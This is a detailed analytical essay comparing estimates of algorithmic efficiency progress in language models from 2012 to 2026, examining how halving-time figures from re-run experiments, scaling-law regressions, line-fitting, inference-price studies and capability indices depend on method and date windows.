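Even the 3.7x gain from Chinchilla scaling depends on the assumption that developers of earlier transformers followed Kaplan's advice. Some probably trained their models less efficiently than that, which would make the gain since 2017 larger. If they had already balanced model size and data well, this part of the gain would disappear, leaving 2.6x over six years.

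### How far to trust the large numbers

The largest experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the 2023 figures are for models about five orders of magnitude larger. The effect of an error in the exponent grows with that distance. Over five orders of magnitude, an exponent that is 0.05 too high inflates the estimated gain by a factor of 1.8, and one that is 0.1 too high inflates it by a factor of 3.2. The revised version's sensitivity analysis gives totals from 485x to 35,860x. Over 11 years, these correspond to halving times of 15 and 9 months, so the yearly rate is much less uncertain than the total.

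There is some evidence that the first version's figure for the transformer was too high. Gundlach and colleagues, whose own figure for 2017 was 91x, cite an estimate by Sanderson and colleagues (2025) of 20x to 50x at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The revised version also halved the estimated gain from LSTMs to transformers at 2023 compute. It left the 3.7x and 2.6x unchanged, so the rate measured against an early transformer stayed the same.

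A better-tuned LSTM could narrow the gap further. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and hardly anyone has done this for LSTMs. In one of the paper's checks, switching off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered an LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers also scaled better than LSTMs on speech, but Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that several translation architectures, including an LSTM-transformer hybrid, improved with more data in much the same way.

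This kind of tuning is part of a more general problem with re-runs, because an old model trained today benefits from knowledge its inventors didn't have. Hernandez and Brown believed that their copy of AlexNet had better starting values than the original, which would make their estimate of progress too low. The reference model in such a study combines an old design with some newer methods, so its effective date is a little later than the original model's.

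The experiments' omissions matter more for recent years. Gundlach and colleagues trained their models on a single collection of web text and ran no experiments on data quality. They put the gain from better datasets at roughly 3x, though the creators of one newer dataset claim 10x. If a threefold gain came entirely after 2017, the total since then would rise from 9.6x to 29x and the halving time would fall from 22 months to 15. The experiments also leave out post-training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, and the period they cover ends before the first reasoning models. The slow rate after 2017 therefore reflects only architecture and the basic training recipe, and is probably too low for progress as a whole.

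### A small-scale window that runs to 2026

More recent evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in 2024. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. In the main contest, everyone uses the same training data, and models are limited to about 124 million active parameters, similar to the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Each record includes its code and training curves, so outsiders can see how the contestant achieved it.

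The records add up to a gain of roughly 30x over a GPT-2-style baseline. Spread over 2019 to 2026, this is about 1.6x a year, or a halving time of around 17 months. But the contest has run only since 2024, and the same gain over two years would be 5.5x a year, or a halving time of 5 months. The longer period is fairer because contestants could start by adding improvements that other researchers had published since 2019. But it hides any recent acceleration, and the records have been falling faster lately.

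The speedrun rate of 1.6x a year nearly matches the average rate from the experiments on LSTMs and transformers, but the two cover different periods. Interpolated to models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP, the experiments give a gain of 155x from 2012 to 2023, or 1.58x a year. That period includes the arrival of the transformer, whereas the speedrun period starts after it. For 2019 to 2023, which both periods cover, the experiments predict a gain of only 2.9x, while the speedrun rate implies 6.8x.

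Some of the speedrun's tricks may work only at this size or for this target, and the experiments may have missed some useful inventions from those years. The contest also fixes the data, which excludes a potentially large source of progress. Counting better data and better use of it might raise the total gain since 2019 to around 300x, or 2.2x a year. That figure is very uncertain because OpenAI published little about how it trained GPT-2, and the starting point of the comparison is partly a guess.

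## Regressions on published models, 2012 to 2023

Re-running old models is slow and covers only the designs that someone chooses to rebuild. Researchers can instead fit one equation to the results that developers have published. If those results are varied enough, the equation separates the improvement that came with larger scale from that which came with later dates. The best-known estimate for language models, a halving time of about 8 months, comes from such a regression.

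### A scaling law with a time trend

Ho and colleagues collected models' scores on WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and on the older Penn Treebank. Researchers had used these tests for many years, so the scores of models from very different dates could be roughly compared. Most of the scores came from around 200 papers, and Ho and colleagues tested another 25 models themselves. For 231 models, they had the loss, publication date, number of parameters and training set size, which are all the data the equation requires.

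They started from the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the loss that no model can avoid. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite model and finite data, and they shrink as N and D grow.

Ho and colleagues then treated algorithmic progress as if each passing year made every model a little larger, and every training set a little bigger, than it really was. This adds a time trend to both terms:

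L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date and Y₀ a reference year. The coefficients a and b measure how fast each term shrinks with time when the scale stays fixed. In the preferred version, A and B differ between the three tests and E is zero, because the data gave no reliable value for it. (Putting E back in changed the halving time only slightly, to 8.8 months.)

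To get a halving time, compare a year of progress with an increase in scale. One year multiplies the model-size term by e^(−a). Raising the logarithm of N by a/α has the same effect, so a year of progress is worth a/α log points of model size. By the same reasoning, it is worth b/β log points of data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two gains add up:

log points per year = a/α + b/β

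halving time in months = 12 × ln(2) / (a/α + b/β)

The first version of the paper has a = 0.004, α = 0.068, b = 0.036 and β = 0.040. With these values, a/α + b/β = 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 log points a year, which is a halving time of 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to 100 random resamples of the data, and the median halving time was 8.4 months.

The scale coefficients α and β affect the result as much as the time coefficients. If β were 0.030 instead of 0.040 and everything else stayed the same, the halving time would be 6.6 months. A regression that underestimates how much scale helps will attribute the difference to algorithmic progress.

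### Why the interval changed

The first version of Ho and colleagues' paper gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. The abstract of the revised version, published later in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. A lower confidence level should make an interval narrower, so something else must have widened it.

The main reason is that the two intervals describe different things. Ho and colleagues fitted about 90 variants of their equation. The first interval comes from the preferred equation alone, whereas the later one pools the results of many. Both versions contain both kinds of estimate, so it is possible to compare like with like:

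| Estimate, with 95% interval | First version | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Several equations pooled | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (0.9 to 24.6) |

Between the versions, Ho and colleagues rechecked the dataset, corrected errors and changed how they pooled results. The first version pooled the ten best-performing combinations of an equation and a tuning setting, so one equation could fill several of the ten places. The NeurIPS version counts each equation once, at its best setting, which leaves more places for equations that give different results.

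The 90% interval for the pooled estimate runs from 1.4x to about 130x per year. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end. The slow end is plausible, though, and it is only a third of the central rate in log points, even before considering the choice of start and end dates.

Correcting the data raised the preferred estimate from 2.7x to 3.9x a year, with no change to the sample window. Most of the increase came from β, which fell from 0.040 to 0.030, while b hardly changed. Ho and colleagues point out that the new estimate is well inside the old interval. But since corrections alone can move the estimate this much, a similar difference between two sample windows isn't good evidence that the rate of progress changed.

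For image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu used an earlier form of the method and found a halving time of 9 months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25. This is much shorter than the 16 months Hernandez and Brown found from re-runs over a similar period. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the gap partly to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target and partly to better software libraries, which also benefit modern re-runs of old models.

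"Algorithmic progress in language models" assumes a constant rate of progress because there were too few models in each year to estimate each year's efficiency separately, which would have been preferable. The models were heavily concentrated in the later years, and the paper warns readers not to conclude that the pace was actually constant.

### Splitting the sample at a cutoff year

Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of algorithmic progress changed. They added a variable equal to 0 for models published before the start of a chosen year and 1 for later models, which let the halving time differ between the two periods. They repeated this for each cutoff year from 2016 to 2020.

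The median halving time was shorter after the cutoff in all five cases. The difference was small for four of the cutoffs and very large for 2017.

The appearance of the transformer in 2017 can't explain why only the 2017 cutoff stands out. The earliest GPT-type transformer in the dataset dates from 2018, so these models arrive in the later period whether the cutoff is 2016, 2017 or 2018. A lasting acceleration at the start of 2017 doesn't fit well either. Shifting the cutoff by one year moves only one year's models between the periods, so a real change of pace should still be visible at the neighbouring cutoffs, if less sharply. Chance seems at least as likely, given how few early models there are.

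Ho and colleagues find no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, and say their test is statistically under-powered, meaning that it could easily miss a real change. The first version's interval for the doubling time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to 0.84 to 2.67 doublings a year, which implies a standard error of about 0.47. Fitting a line to half the window multiplies the standard error of its slope by about 2.8, and comparing two such halves multiplies it by another 1.4. By this rough calculation, the rate would have to rise by more than 3.5 doublings a year, from 1.4 to about 5, for the difference to be statistically significant. The real test is probably somewhat more sensitive, because both periods share the same scale coefficients, but it could plausibly miss a doubling of the rate.

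In a simpler check in the same paper, Ho and colleagues plotted how much compute was used by models that matched an older model's score. In the first version, the halving time was 14.9 months for models that matched Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, but 5.9 months for those that matched GPT-2. In the NeurIPS version, it was 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 months for a newer target called ALiBi. Both revised figures imply slower progress than the estimate for the whole period, whereas the cutoff test had suggested faster progress in later years. Ho and colleagues don't rely on these results because each series contains only a few models and the halving time depends heavily on the target.

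### Which two models to compare

The choice of dates has a much clearer effect on estimates of how much of the improvement came from algorithms and how much from scale. Ho and colleagues estimated these shares with Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the causes of an improvement one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each cause contributes.

They applied this to pairs of models. The pairs start with a recurrent neural network (RNN) from 2012, an LSTM from 2016 or a transformer from 2018. The last end point is Gopher, a large language model that DeepMind released in 2021. Adding the paper's separate figures for parameter efficiency and data efficiency gives the share of the improvement due to algorithms:

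| Start | To LSTM (2016) | To transformer (2018) | To GPT-2 (2019) | To Gopher (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) | 41% | 33% | 25% | 22% |
| LSTM (2016) | | 21% | 13% | 15% |
| Transformer (2018) | | | 5% | 13% |

The rest is due to larger models and more data. Most shares in the NeurIPS version are within three percentage points of these, but the share for the 2012 RNN to GPT-2 is 33% instead of 25%.

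Comparing 2012 with 2016 suggests that algorithms accounted for about 40% of progress, while comparing 2018 with 2019 suggests 5%. Ho and colleagues summarise the contribution of algorithms as 5% to 40%, which matches the spread across these comparisons. That range mostly reflects the choice of dates rather than a margin of error.

The share falls because developers scaled up faster, not because algorithmic progress slowed. The equation behind the table assumes the same rate of algorithmic progress in every year. The period between the 2018 transformer and GPT-2 includes about one year of algorithmic progress and a large increase in both model size and data. Extending the comparison to Gopher adds two more years of algorithmic progress, and the share rises to 13%.

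In image recognition, too, the share of improvement attributed to algorithms depends on which models are compared. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 to algorithms, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later model that used far more data. Their equation also assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress.

### What weakens an early start

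Given how noisy short windows are, starting in 2012 looks attractive. The extra years add less information than their number suggests, for three reasons.

The simplest is that there are few models from before 2017, and each of them can move the fitted trend a lot.

Those models were also tested under different conditions. Older models usually split text into whole words, while GPT and its successors used fragments of words. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which this change alone lowered an LSTM's perplexity by about 30%. (Perplexity is e^L, so lower is better.) They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so the change is equivalent to more than three years of progress and would appear in the data as a one-time jump around 2018 or 2019. By contrast, GPT-2's scores on Wikipedia text were worse than they would otherwise have been, because its training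 data left out Wikipedia.

These effects don't seem to matter much over the whole period. Controlling for vocabulary size gave an estimate of 8.0 months in the first version, close to the main result. The effects would be more likely to matter over a short window that began or ended near the change.

A more serious difficulty is that scale increased over time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of better algorithms. Ho and colleagues list this among the main limits of their work. Suppose every model in a given year used the same compute, and this amount tripled each year. Any improvement could then be due to scale, algorithms or both, and no regression could separate the two. The estimate has to come from models of different sizes released at about the same time. Later years have many more of these than early years, so an earlier start date lengthens the window without adding many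 of the comparisons the method needs.

One of the alternative equations uses total compute in place of separate terms for model size and data. Its estimated exponent on scale is only 0.004, so scale appears to barely help, nearly all improvement is attributed to time, and the halving time comes out at 1 to 5 months. Ho and colleagues reasonably reject this equation because it treats a one-parameter model with an enormous dataset as equivalent to a balanced model with the same compute. But it shows how underestimating the effect of scale inflates the estimated rate of algorithmic progress.

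Another alternative counts all the text a model saw in training, including repeats. In the first version, the estimate is 3.5 months without the models whose number of passes through the data is unknown, and 9.1 months with them, assuming one pass each. In the corrected dataset, the estimate is 3.0 months without those models and 1.7 months with them, though the interval for the 1.7-month estimate includes negative values. The two samples differ by about 100 models. The estimate can therefore depend more on which models have complete records than on which years the sample covers.

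The third problem is the change of architecture. Ho and colleagues used 103 transformers and 127 other models, most of which were recurrent networks such as LSTMs. A window that starts in 2012 therefore averages progress within the older designs, progress within transformers and the gains from switching to transformers.

Ho and colleagues also tried to estimate progress using only non-transformer models. In the first version of their paper, the central halving time was 8.8 months, close to the main figure, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that the compute needed for a given score rose over time, so the data from older designs alone can't establish whether it rose or fell. The similar central value is therefore not evidence that the pace was the same before and after the transformer.

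The equation also includes a term that lowers the loss of every transformer by a fixed proportion. In the first version of the paper, using a transformer instead of an older design is equivalent to having 7.2 times as much compute, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The estimate in the NeurIPS version is 9.6 times. Either figure amounts to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

If the transformer's arrival had steepened the overall trend, accounting for it separately should leave a slower rate for the remaining progress. The first version's coefficients instead imply a faster rate, about 5.7 months compared with 8.7 months without the extra term. Those coefficients are much too uncertain to treat this as a finding. More likely, the dataset can't separate a jump from a trend.

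### The 22,000-fold extrapolation

The 8-month halving time is often quoted together with an estimate that better algorithms improved performance from 2014 to 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Ho and colleagues calculated this figure by extrapolating their trend over that period. They call the extrapolation naive, and they did not observe a gain of even 10,000x in their data.

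This is partly because early researchers never trained models with very large amounts of compute, so there is no comparison that would reveal such a gain. Ho and colleagues also warn that some improvements work only at certain scales. Their results give no good reason to think a tiny modern model could match a huge old one.

The total also depends heavily on the rate and the dates. A gain of 22,000x over nine years corresponds to a halving time of 7.5 months. At the first version's 8.4 months, the total would be about 7,400x, and at the NeurIPS version's 6.1 months, it would be about 210,000x. At 22.5 months, the slow end of the pooled 90% interval, it would be 28x. Extending the trend back to 2012 at 7.5 months would add two years and raise the total to about 200,000x. The yearly rate is the better number to compare, because small differences in it compound into very large differences in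 the total.

### How the estimate has held up

The experiments that Gundlach and colleagues published in 2025 and later revised are the best check on these regressions, because they cover the same years by a different method. Their revised total for 2012 to 2023 is 3,360x, compared with the regression's 200,000x. In log points, that is 0.74 a year compared with 1.11, or about two-thirds of the rate. Some of the remaining gap comes from a difference in definition, since the regression counts better training data as algorithmic progress and the experiments didn't test it. Including the threefold gain that they suggest for data would raise their rate to 0.84. An average halving time between 7 and 12 months for this period looks reasonable on either method.

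The idea of a steady trend that applies at every scale has done worse. For models trained with about 10²² FLOP, the regression puts the transformer's advantage at 6.6x in the first version and 8.4x in the second. The experiments put it at 352x for a similar amount of compute. In the regression, transformers and older designs share the same scale exponents, so the transformer's advantage can hardly grow with compute as it does in the experiments. (The experimental figure is itself a long extrapolation, so the truth may well lie in between.)

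Ho and colleagues had tried an equation with separate exponents for transformers. On the corrected dataset, it predicted the scores of held-out models slightly better than the preferred equation, with a mean squared error of 0.044 instead of 0.047. The difference is too small to be conclusive, but it is consistent with the experiments.

Ho and colleagues argued that progress had not slowed since the transformer was introduced, because the rate after a 2018 cutoff was, if anything, slightly faster. The experiments give a halving time of 22 months for 2017 to 2023 when measured against an early transformer. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the cutoff test could have missed a large slowdown and the regression also counts gains from better data. The regression may also have attributed to the passage of time some of the advantage that transformers gained from being trained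 with more compute. If so, extrapolating its 8-month halving time also assumes that training compute will keep growing as it did before 2023.

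## Efficiency estimates from models released since 2022

The 8-month halving time describes a period that ended in 2023, before the first reasoning models. Researchers have since estimated the rate from newer models alone, and most of their central figures lie between 3x and 60x a year. But these estimates also differ in which tests they use, how they count compute and which models they include, so a higher figure doesn't by itself mean that progress sped up.

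### A line for each level of capability

The simplest method is to pick a level of capability and measure how quickly the training compute needed to reach it falls. The researcher finds the first model that reached the level, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any earlier one. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of these compute figures over time gives the yearly reduction. Epoch AI calls this the "lines on a graph" approach.

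As in the re-run studies, each level has its own start date. The first model to reach a level sets both that date and the compute used as the baseline for later savings. If that model used 100 units of compute and the most efficient model a year later used 10, the rate is 10x a year. If a more careful developer had reached the level first with 40 units, the rate would be 4x a year, even though the later model is the same.

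Starting from the first model to reach a capability level probably biases estimates of progress upwards. If that model is inefficient, it raises the starting point, whereas inefficient models released later have no effect because the trend line follows only models that set a new record for low compute. The first model to reach a new level is often very large and comes from a developer who cared more about capability than about saving compute.

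*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the method as a check on its main estimate. It sorts models into overlapping bands of capability, each 0.3 units wide on a scale where the best models gain about 0.55 units a year. Ten bands contained enough models to fit a line. The compute needed to reach a given band fell by between 2x and 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. The geometric mean of the ten yearly factors is 15x, and the arithmetic mean is 79x.

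Neighbouring bands can give very different estimates. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gives 300x a year and the band from 1.4 to 1.7 gives 10x, though they share two-thirds of their range. Moving the target by 0.1 units, about two months of progress at the frontier, changes which models qualify and so can change which one comes first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reasonably calls the method quite unreliable.

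### Sixty-fold or sixteen-fold a year

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the same method at the centre. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the risks of advanced AI. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used tests. It draws a line for every fifth point on the index:

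| Score to reach | First model | Last model | Models on the line | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2023 | August 2025 | 7 | 16x |
| 10 | March 2023 | April 2024 | 3 | 70x |
| 15 | March 2023 | July 2025 | 6 | 11x |
| 20 | March 2023 | July 2025 | 8 | 9x |
| 25 | July 2024 | July 2025 | 7 | 210x |
| 30 | December 2024 | September 2025 | 5 | 17x |
| 35 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 5 | 26x |
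| 40 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 6 | 16x |
| 45 | February 2025 | September 2025 | 6 | 30,000x |

Three higher levels have only two models each. They count towards the median but have no weight in the mean.

MIRI reports a weighted mean of about 60x a year, or a halving time of 2 months, and a median of 16x, or a halving time of 2.9 months. The weights are subjective. Although the mean is an average of logarithms, it still depends a lot on two of the nine lines. Leaving out the 45-point level reduces it from 57x to 25x, and leaving out the 25-point level as well reduces it to 17x, almost the same as the median.

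The 30,000x estimate is so high mostly because it is based on a short window. The line for 45 points falls roughly 330-fold in less than seven months, which is already hard to believe, and scaling that fall to a full year multiplies it by about another 90.

The line for 10 points ends in April 2024 because no later model in the data reached that score with less compute. If the same fall in compute is spread over the period up to September 2025, when the data end, the rate drops from 70x to about 6x a year.

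Missing records also affect the start dates. GPT-4 scored 21.5 and was the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, so all four lines start from its compute. GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored 8.3 a few months earlier, but nobody outside OpenAI knows its training compute well enough to include it. Developers surely didn't need a model as large as GPT-4 to score 5, so the line for that level shows the excess compute as a later efficiency gain.

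### The dispute over the first models

A critic objected that two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the result. Both had a reputation for using a lot of compute to make up for weaker algorithms. Any competent developer who later matched them would seem to have made rapid progress.

The author replied that the lines for 30, 35 and 40 points are also steep, at 16x to 26x a year, and include neither model. Rerunning the analysis without the two models left the median at 16x and reduced the weighted mean from 57x to 44x. Even without Grok 3, the line for 45 points falls by more than 3,000x a year. The critic accepted that the two models weren't the main cause, but thought the drop in the mean was large for removing two data points, and still distrusted a method whose results varied so much.

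The reply settles the narrow question, but the starting points remain doubtful. OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level earlier and plausibly with less compute, but it has no good compute estimate, so the trend line starts with Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. The author agrees that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. The critic suggested reporting two rates, one for catching up with models like Grok and Llama and another for catching up with the more efficient GPT, Claude and Gemini models. That would be better than one average if developers published enough data.

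Restricting the analysis to models released from July 2024 onwards tests the effect of the start date directly. It gives a median of 17x and a weighted mean of 71x, compared with 16x and 57x for the full period. The median hardly changes, so within these three years the method seems to matter more than the dates. MIRI's overall guess for the following year is 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. The critic's forecast for one DeepSeek model implied a reduction of about 13x, so by then the two estimates weren't far apart.

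### Estimating the effect of compute first

The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* doesn't need a separate line for each level. It assumes that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The usual difficulty of separating compute from better algorithms is smaller here, because k comes from models of different sizes in the same family, which share one recipe. Three families had enough data: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Their average k is 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so:

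yearly factor = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6x

The estimated efficiency gain depends heavily on which model family is used to estimate k. It is 5x a year with LLaMA, 4x with LLaMA 2 and 20x with LLaMA 3.1, and the range is 1x to 50x when the uncertainty in each estimate is included. LLaMA 3.1 has the lowest k, and a lower k means that more of the improvement is attributed to algorithms. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

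Other choices change the estimate even when the dates stay the same. Following the models with the highest b, instead of the most capable ones, raises it from 6x to 9x. Estimating k from all models with known compute lowers it to 2.7x, but that k probably includes some of the effect of better algorithms. A plain regression on compute and release date gives 20x. Adding distilled models, which learn partly from a larger model's output, gives 5x. These estimates all come from the same collection of models, and they cover most of the range in the published literature.

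### Letting each period have its own level

Most of these methods fit a constant rate of progress. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) instead estimate a separate efficiency level for each of three periods. They collected 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They left out reasoning models because their data didn't include the compute those models use while answering.

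Their equation is:

logit(score) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The logit, ln(score/(1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point means more. The developer effect captures a company's lasting advantage over others, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The period effect captures progress that all developers share. To express it as a gain in compute efficiency, divide it by 0.789 and raise 10 to that power:

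| Period | Period effect | Efficiency compared with the first period |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to September 2023 | 0 | 1x |
| October 2023 to June 2024 | 0.702 | 7.8x |
| July 2024 to March 2025 | 0.692 | 7.5x |

Mertens and colleagues report an overall gain of 7.5x, which is about 3.5x a year between the midpoints of the first and last periods. But all of the gain happened between the first and second periods, at about 10x a year. A researcher would therefore have found very fast progress using data that ended in mid-2024, but none using data that started in late 2023.

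The halt may not be real. The two later effects have standard errors of 0.18 and 0.13. If these errors are treated as independent, which is only a rough approximation, the data are consistent with progress of up to about 5x a year between the second and third periods. The dates are also imperfect. Most of the models come from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and many are modified versions of the same base models. A 2025 version of a 2023 model counts as a 2025 release but builds on the older model's training, which could hide some of the later progress.

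The estimates also depend on which developers are included. For the 122 models from major developers, the regression coefficients imply that efficiency was 1.5x its first-period level in the second period and 2.2x in the third. That looks like slow, steady progress rather than a jump followed by a halt, although neither gain is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Mertens and colleagues also tracked the least compute that any model needed to reach a fixed score, much as the line-fitting method does. For a score of 15% (after correcting for lucky guesses), this minimum fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when they included small ones. Over the period from January 2023 to March 2025, these reductions average about 6x and 60x a year.

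So one dataset gives estimates of about 3.5x, 6x or 60x a year over roughly the same period. The 50-fold fall starts with a Google model and ends with an Nvidia one. In log terms, progress shared across companies explains only about half of that fall, and the difference between the two companies explains the rest. Fitting a line through the most efficient models includes that difference in the rate of progress, while the period effects exclude it.

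### Measuring the price of an answer

Efficiency estimates based on training compute leave out the cost of using a model, which can be large. The MIRI analysis compares two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was released 7.5 months later. The newer model performed better with about an eleventh of the training compute, a large efficiency gain by that measure. But it generated about seven times as much text to complete the same tests and, at the author's preferred prices, cost about eleven times as much to run.

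In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running models from April 2024 to November 2025. (This study is separate from the experiments with LSTMs and transformers that Hans Gundlach also led.) They multiplied the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that each model processed during a test by the lowest available price per token. They then estimated how fast the cost of achieving a given score fell.

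Prices also fall when companies accept smaller profits or buy better chips. To reduce the effect of profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so competition should keep prices near costs. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost of a given score fell 4.6x a year. Hardware costs fell 30% a year, which leaves:

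4.60 × 0.70 = 3.22x a year

The 90% interval is 1.54x to 6.75x, and the result for a set of competition mathematics problems is almost the same, at 3.28x. The 90% interval may be too narrow because a model whose price changed can appear more than once among the 35 observations, and repeated observations of one model aren't independent.

Restricting the sample to the best models changes the estimate even more. With all open-weight models included, the GPQA figure is 0.85x a year, which means that the cost of a given score rose slightly after the hardware adjustment, although the interval runs from 0.43x to 1.70x. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming for other things, such as speed or skills that the test doesn't measure. The 3.22x rate therefore applies to the cheapest way to get a given score, not to a typical model.

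A later start date may have lowered the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues. Earlier research, with data from late 2022 or 2023, had found token prices falling by 10x to 1,000x a year. Gundlach and colleagues give their later start as one reason for their lower figures, because prices may fall unusually fast in the first months of a new technology. They also counted the extra tokens that newer models use and had many more models for each test, but they don't estimate how much each difference contributes.

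The estimate also varies with the performance target, as it did for image recognition. Before the hardware adjustment, and with proprietary models included, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7 a year for the lowest. The higher bands also have later start dates, so it's hard to say whether prices fell faster because the target was harder or because the window was more recent.

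### Separating the window from the method

Applying the same method to old and new models would isolate the effect of the window. The closest comparison is between two regressions. Ho and colleagues' preferred equation gave 2.7x or 3.9x a year for 2012 to 2023, depending on the version of the data. The period effects in a newer regression give about 3.5x a year for late 2022 to early 2025. The regressions use different tests, and only the newer one separates out the advantages of individual developers, but they show no clear acceleration before reasoning models.

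Line-fitting does show an acceleration. Ho and colleagues fitted similar lines to models published up to 2023 and found efficiency gains of only about 1.7x to 4x a year, while the medians from the newer line-fitting studies are 10x and 16x. However, the older lines are based on how well models predict text, and the newer ones on how well models answer questions. Post-training can greatly improve a model's answers without making it better at predicting Wikipedia articles, so some of the apparent acceleration is progress that the older test couldn't detect.

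The newer studies may also miss some of the compute behind that progress. The training figures in the MIRI analysis mostly cover pre-training alone. Its author expects post-training to add less than 10% for most models, which would hardly matter, but Grok 4 is a clear exception. The total for a distilled model also leaves out the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. In Epoch AI's example, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the training compute. Whether this counts as progress depends on the question, because distillation reduces the compute needed to copy existing capabilities but doesn't help a developer go beyond the best existing model with the same compute.

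### Two best guesses from 2026

Anson Ho, who led the regression study for 2012 to 2023, now puts the rate well above his earlier estimate. Writing for Epoch AI in 2026, he gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, for all training compute including post-training. He argues that several imperfect methods all point to progress of at least several times a year, and that most don't fully capture post-training. Better data could account for much of the gain. He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that used about the same training compute but scored much higher on a general knowledge test, which implies progress of 2x to 5x a year.

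Ho also gives reasons for doubt. His earlier regression assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and a colleague's criticism suggests that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. Developers may also train models to do well on popular tests without improving them as much elsewhere. Finally, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10x a year would mean a million-fold gain between them, which he finds hard to reconcile with their similar designs.

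A one-time gain would remove some of this tension. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly 10x efficiency gain on science and mathematics tests. Suppose everything else improved at 3x a year. The average over a two-year window that includes the arrival of reasoning models would then be 9.5x a year, close to Ho's guess, but the average over an eleven-year window would be only 3.7x. If nothing similar followed, the rate would return to 3x. Ho also thinks progress may have sped up in recent years. Under either explanation, 10x a year need not have been the normal rate since GPT-2.

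*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a much lower estimate than Ho's 10x. It combines four published estimates into a rate of 0.92 log points a year, or 2.5x, with a range from about 1.5x to 7.5x. The paper is about how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, so its main input is the 3.22x estimate from prices, with three estimates of training efficiency as a cross-check. The gap between 2.5x and 10x isn't evidence that progress slowed during 2026, because the paper contains no new measurement of efficiency. It also mainly estimates how efficiently a model at a given level can be run, while Ho estimates how efficiently one can be trained.

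## Capability trends that end before or after reasoning models

Capability trends need only test scores and release dates, not the compute figures that efficiency estimates require, so they cover the periods both before and after reasoning models arrived. This makes them the best evidence on how a measured rate changes when the data end before or after that arrival. But they measure growth in what the best models can do, regardless of cost. Converting that growth into a rate of algorithmic progress requires further assumptions, which affect the estimate as much as the dates do.

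### A break in April 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to a growing set of test results. Each AI model has a capability, and each test has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model should score 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. A rate in points per year means nothing by itself, as Epoch AI explains, but a change in the rate indicates faster or slower progress.

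Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It fits two straight lines that meet at a break to the 17 models that set a record. The best-fitting break is 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 1.3 to 3.1. METR's time horizons show a similar change, with a 40% faster trend from October 2024.

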